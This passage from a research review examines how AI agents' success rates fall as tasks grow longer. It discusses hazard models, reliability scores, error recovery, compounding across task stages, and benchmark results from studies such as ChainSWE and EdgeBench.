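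*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Ord, applied this model to METR's data, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an 80% chance falls to 64%, and doubling the length again lowers it to 41%. The model fitted well at first, but later analyses found that success fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

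Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per action and half carry 5%. Average success would be 59% after 30 actions and 36% after 318. Someone who assumed a single error rate, based on the 30-action result, would predict 0.4% success after 318 actions and might conclude from the higher actual figure that agents become more careful as they work. But the risk is constant within each task. The average is higher than predicted because the agent completes most of the easy tasks, even though it fails nearly all the hard ones.

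### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Inconsistency does more harm in long tasks, because an agent that occasionally fails at a familiar step has many more chances to do so. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models had become more dependable as well as more accurate. The Princeton team ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were.

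Their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to such changes and accurate confidence, rose only slightly over the two years, despite large gains in accuracy. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and minimal on GAIA. Models coped well with broken tools but less well with rephrased requests. The models' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it didn't get better at separating successes from failures.

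One part of the score needs careful reading. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, the study measures how consistent its results are as:

**Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>**

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model that went from never solving a task to solving it half the time would therefore score as less consistent, even though most users would consider it an improvement. The measure sensibly separates reliability from accuracy, but agents could become much more useful while their scores on it improve slowly. The study also covers only two benchmarks, both short, with one scaffold for each.

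### Recovery and accumulated confusion

Real agents can repair many of their mistakes, but the simple calculation assumes they can't repair any. If an agent made an error in 1% of its actions but fixed four out of five, its effective error rate would be 0.2%, and its success rate over 318 actions would rise from 4% to 53%. Recovery probably explains much of the success on very long coding tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model had scored 56% on MirrorCode by July 2026, in runs that could last for weeks. If 1% of actions contained a fatal error, a run of even 1,000 actions would almost never succeed.

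*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studied recovery in agents that operate graphical interfaces. It examined 2,230 runs in which the agent left the correct path early, and checked whether the agent returned within its next three decisions. The success rate was about 10 percentage points higher when the agent returned, after adjustment for the task, the model and earlier progress. Some of that difference may be because minor mistakes are easier to fix. Even when the agent recovered every time it went off course, as it did in 1,301 runs, only 31% of runs succeeded.

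Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

The same study had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the study sampled only failed runs, it can't measure how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

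Zhao ran a controlled test of whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31 points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models wrote out answers without using tools, so the size of the effect may be different for agents.

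### What long tests add beyond matched short ones

A low score on a long task can have three causes. The task has more steps, its steps are harder, or earlier work makes later steps harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a July position paper from Tencent, propose a way to separate the first cause from the third:

1. Divide a long task into stages, each with its own test of success.
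2. Start the agent from a correct checkpoint before each stage and measure how often it passes.
3. Multiply these success rates to get the expected success rate for the whole task.
4. Run the same agent through the whole task without resets and compare.

They call the result the horizon residual:

**Horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)**

If an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time, its expected success rate is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. An observed rate of 41% gives a residual of zero, so compounding alone explains the low score. An observed rate of 10%, about a quarter of the expected rate, gives a residual of 1.41. The residual can also be negative if the agent learns something early that helps it later.

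Measuring the shortfall precisely takes many full runs. By the paper's approximation, 100 attempts at each stage and 100 full runs would put the shortfall in this example between a factor of two and a factor of eight. With only 20 full runs, it could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of 15. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a checkpoint can reveal how to break down the problem, which the agent would otherwise have to work out.

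Peng and colleagues collected results from other studies and ran no experiments of their own. ChainSWE tested agents on 304 software issues arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same, so harder tasks can't explain the drop. When agents built on their own changes, 318 of their 663 later failures were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code.

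SWE-Milestone found a larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. On the scikit-learn project, an agent fell from 93% to 21%. These comparisons are strong evidence that earlier work can damage later work, at least in software. They don't give a residual, because nobody multiplied the separate scores to predict the score for the whole sequence. Peng and colleagues found no study that carried out the full procedure, so the size of the effect beyond ordinary compounding is still unknown.

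### Where agents break as tasks grow

In an April 2026 study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks step by step in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They either inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or joined several short tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs. Success fell sharply in every area, but at different points. It dropped at the first extension for robot-arm tasks and after very few for web tasks, but held up longer for operating-system and database tasks.

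The paper gives exact success rates for the robot arms.

| Level | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tasks | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| First extension | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Second extension | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Third extension | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If each extension had added one task as easy as the first, compounding would have reduced GPT-5-mini's success rate to 74% after the third. But these tests are weak evidence about agents that can correct themselves. The model wrote its whole plan before the simulator executed it, so it could not notice a dropped block and pick it up. The rates also appear to come from only 27 attempts per level.

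For websites and operating systems, the selection of tasks makes the decline look steeper than it is. The researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its score would have dropped somewhat even on a second attempt at the same tasks.

A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels closely matched a human annotator's on 40 of them. Common failures included planning errors and forgetting an early instruction, such as a request to buy only new products. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone probably won't fix these problems. Their experiment can't establish that, because it tested two models from 2025 and no stronger successors. Later models have made large gains on long computer tasks.

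The effect of length also depends on the field. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested 10 open models on 396 tasks, in over 23,000 runs. In software engineering, average partial credit fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person under five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take over two hours. In document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Merging more files may take a person much longer without making the work much harder for an agent. Some models also moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so a model's rank on shorter tasks doesn't always predict its rank on longer ones.

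### Learning during a long run

Long tasks also give an agent time to learn, which short tests can't measure. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) has 134 tasks in six fields, from scientific data analysis to office work and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt, and could submit work to a hidden judge for feedback. The scores below are averages on a scale of 0 to 100 and count the best work so far, so they can't fall during a run.

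| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Formal mathematics, 12 hours | Professional knowledge work, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 24.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 37.0 |

The models ranked in the same order after two hours as after twelve. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours also predicted each model's average score in the remaining hours to within about a point. This is good evidence that early results predict later ones on the same tasks, but only for averages, since individual runs often stalled for hours and then jumped.

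First attempts were much less informative. On 18 tasks chosen because models started from similar scores, GPT-5.5 improved its score about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, which was released seven months earlier. A test that ended after the first attempt would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

The researchers also checked whether the gains came just from repeated tries. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour runs. Keeping its earlier work and feedback therefore helped, whereas in ChainSWE an agent's own earlier changes hurt its performance. One likely reason for the difference is that EdgeBench's judge kept returning scores and diagnostics, so agents could tell which changes to keep. In one run on gravitational-wave data, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions clearly improved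 its best score, but they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0.

Few real projects have such a judge. Learning may also depend on the task, since Epoch AI reports that models improved little or not at all when they played a long strategy board game repeatedly.

### From checkable to open-ended tasks

Most of this evidence concerns long tasks with clear tests of success, for which researchers have thousands of runs and several controlled comparisons, mostly in software. There is much less evidence on whether success at checkable work carries over to open-ended work. In August, Epoch AI still considered it unclear how far training carries over to tasks that are harder to verify.

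In EdgeBench, ranking models by their scores in formal mathematics would have been a poor guide to their performance in professional knowledge work. GLM-5.1 trailed Opus 4.8 by 30 points in mathematics, where a program checks every proof, but by less than 4 in knowledge work, where many tasks are graded against detailed criteria. It also beat GPT-5.4 at knowledge work despite scoring much lower in mathematics. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two fields differ in subject as well as in how easily results can be checked, and there were only 13 mathematics tasks and 19 knowledge tasks.

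The other direct evidence comes from small tests with human graders. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they completed software projects lasting days. In Epoch's test on its own work, two models that tied on its index finished 17 points apart. Both results suggest that scores on checkable tasks miss something, but neither separates the effect of open-endedness from the effects of subject, task length or chance.

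A better test would keep the project the same and change only how precisely the instructions define success. One group of agents could receive a program and an exact list of improvements with tests, while a second group, using the same models, receives the program and a request to make it easier for new users. Experts would grade all the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models that did best with the list also did best without it, scores on checkable tasks would be a reasonable guide to how agents rank on open-ended work. The experts' grades would also show how much quality falls when agents have to decide what to improve.
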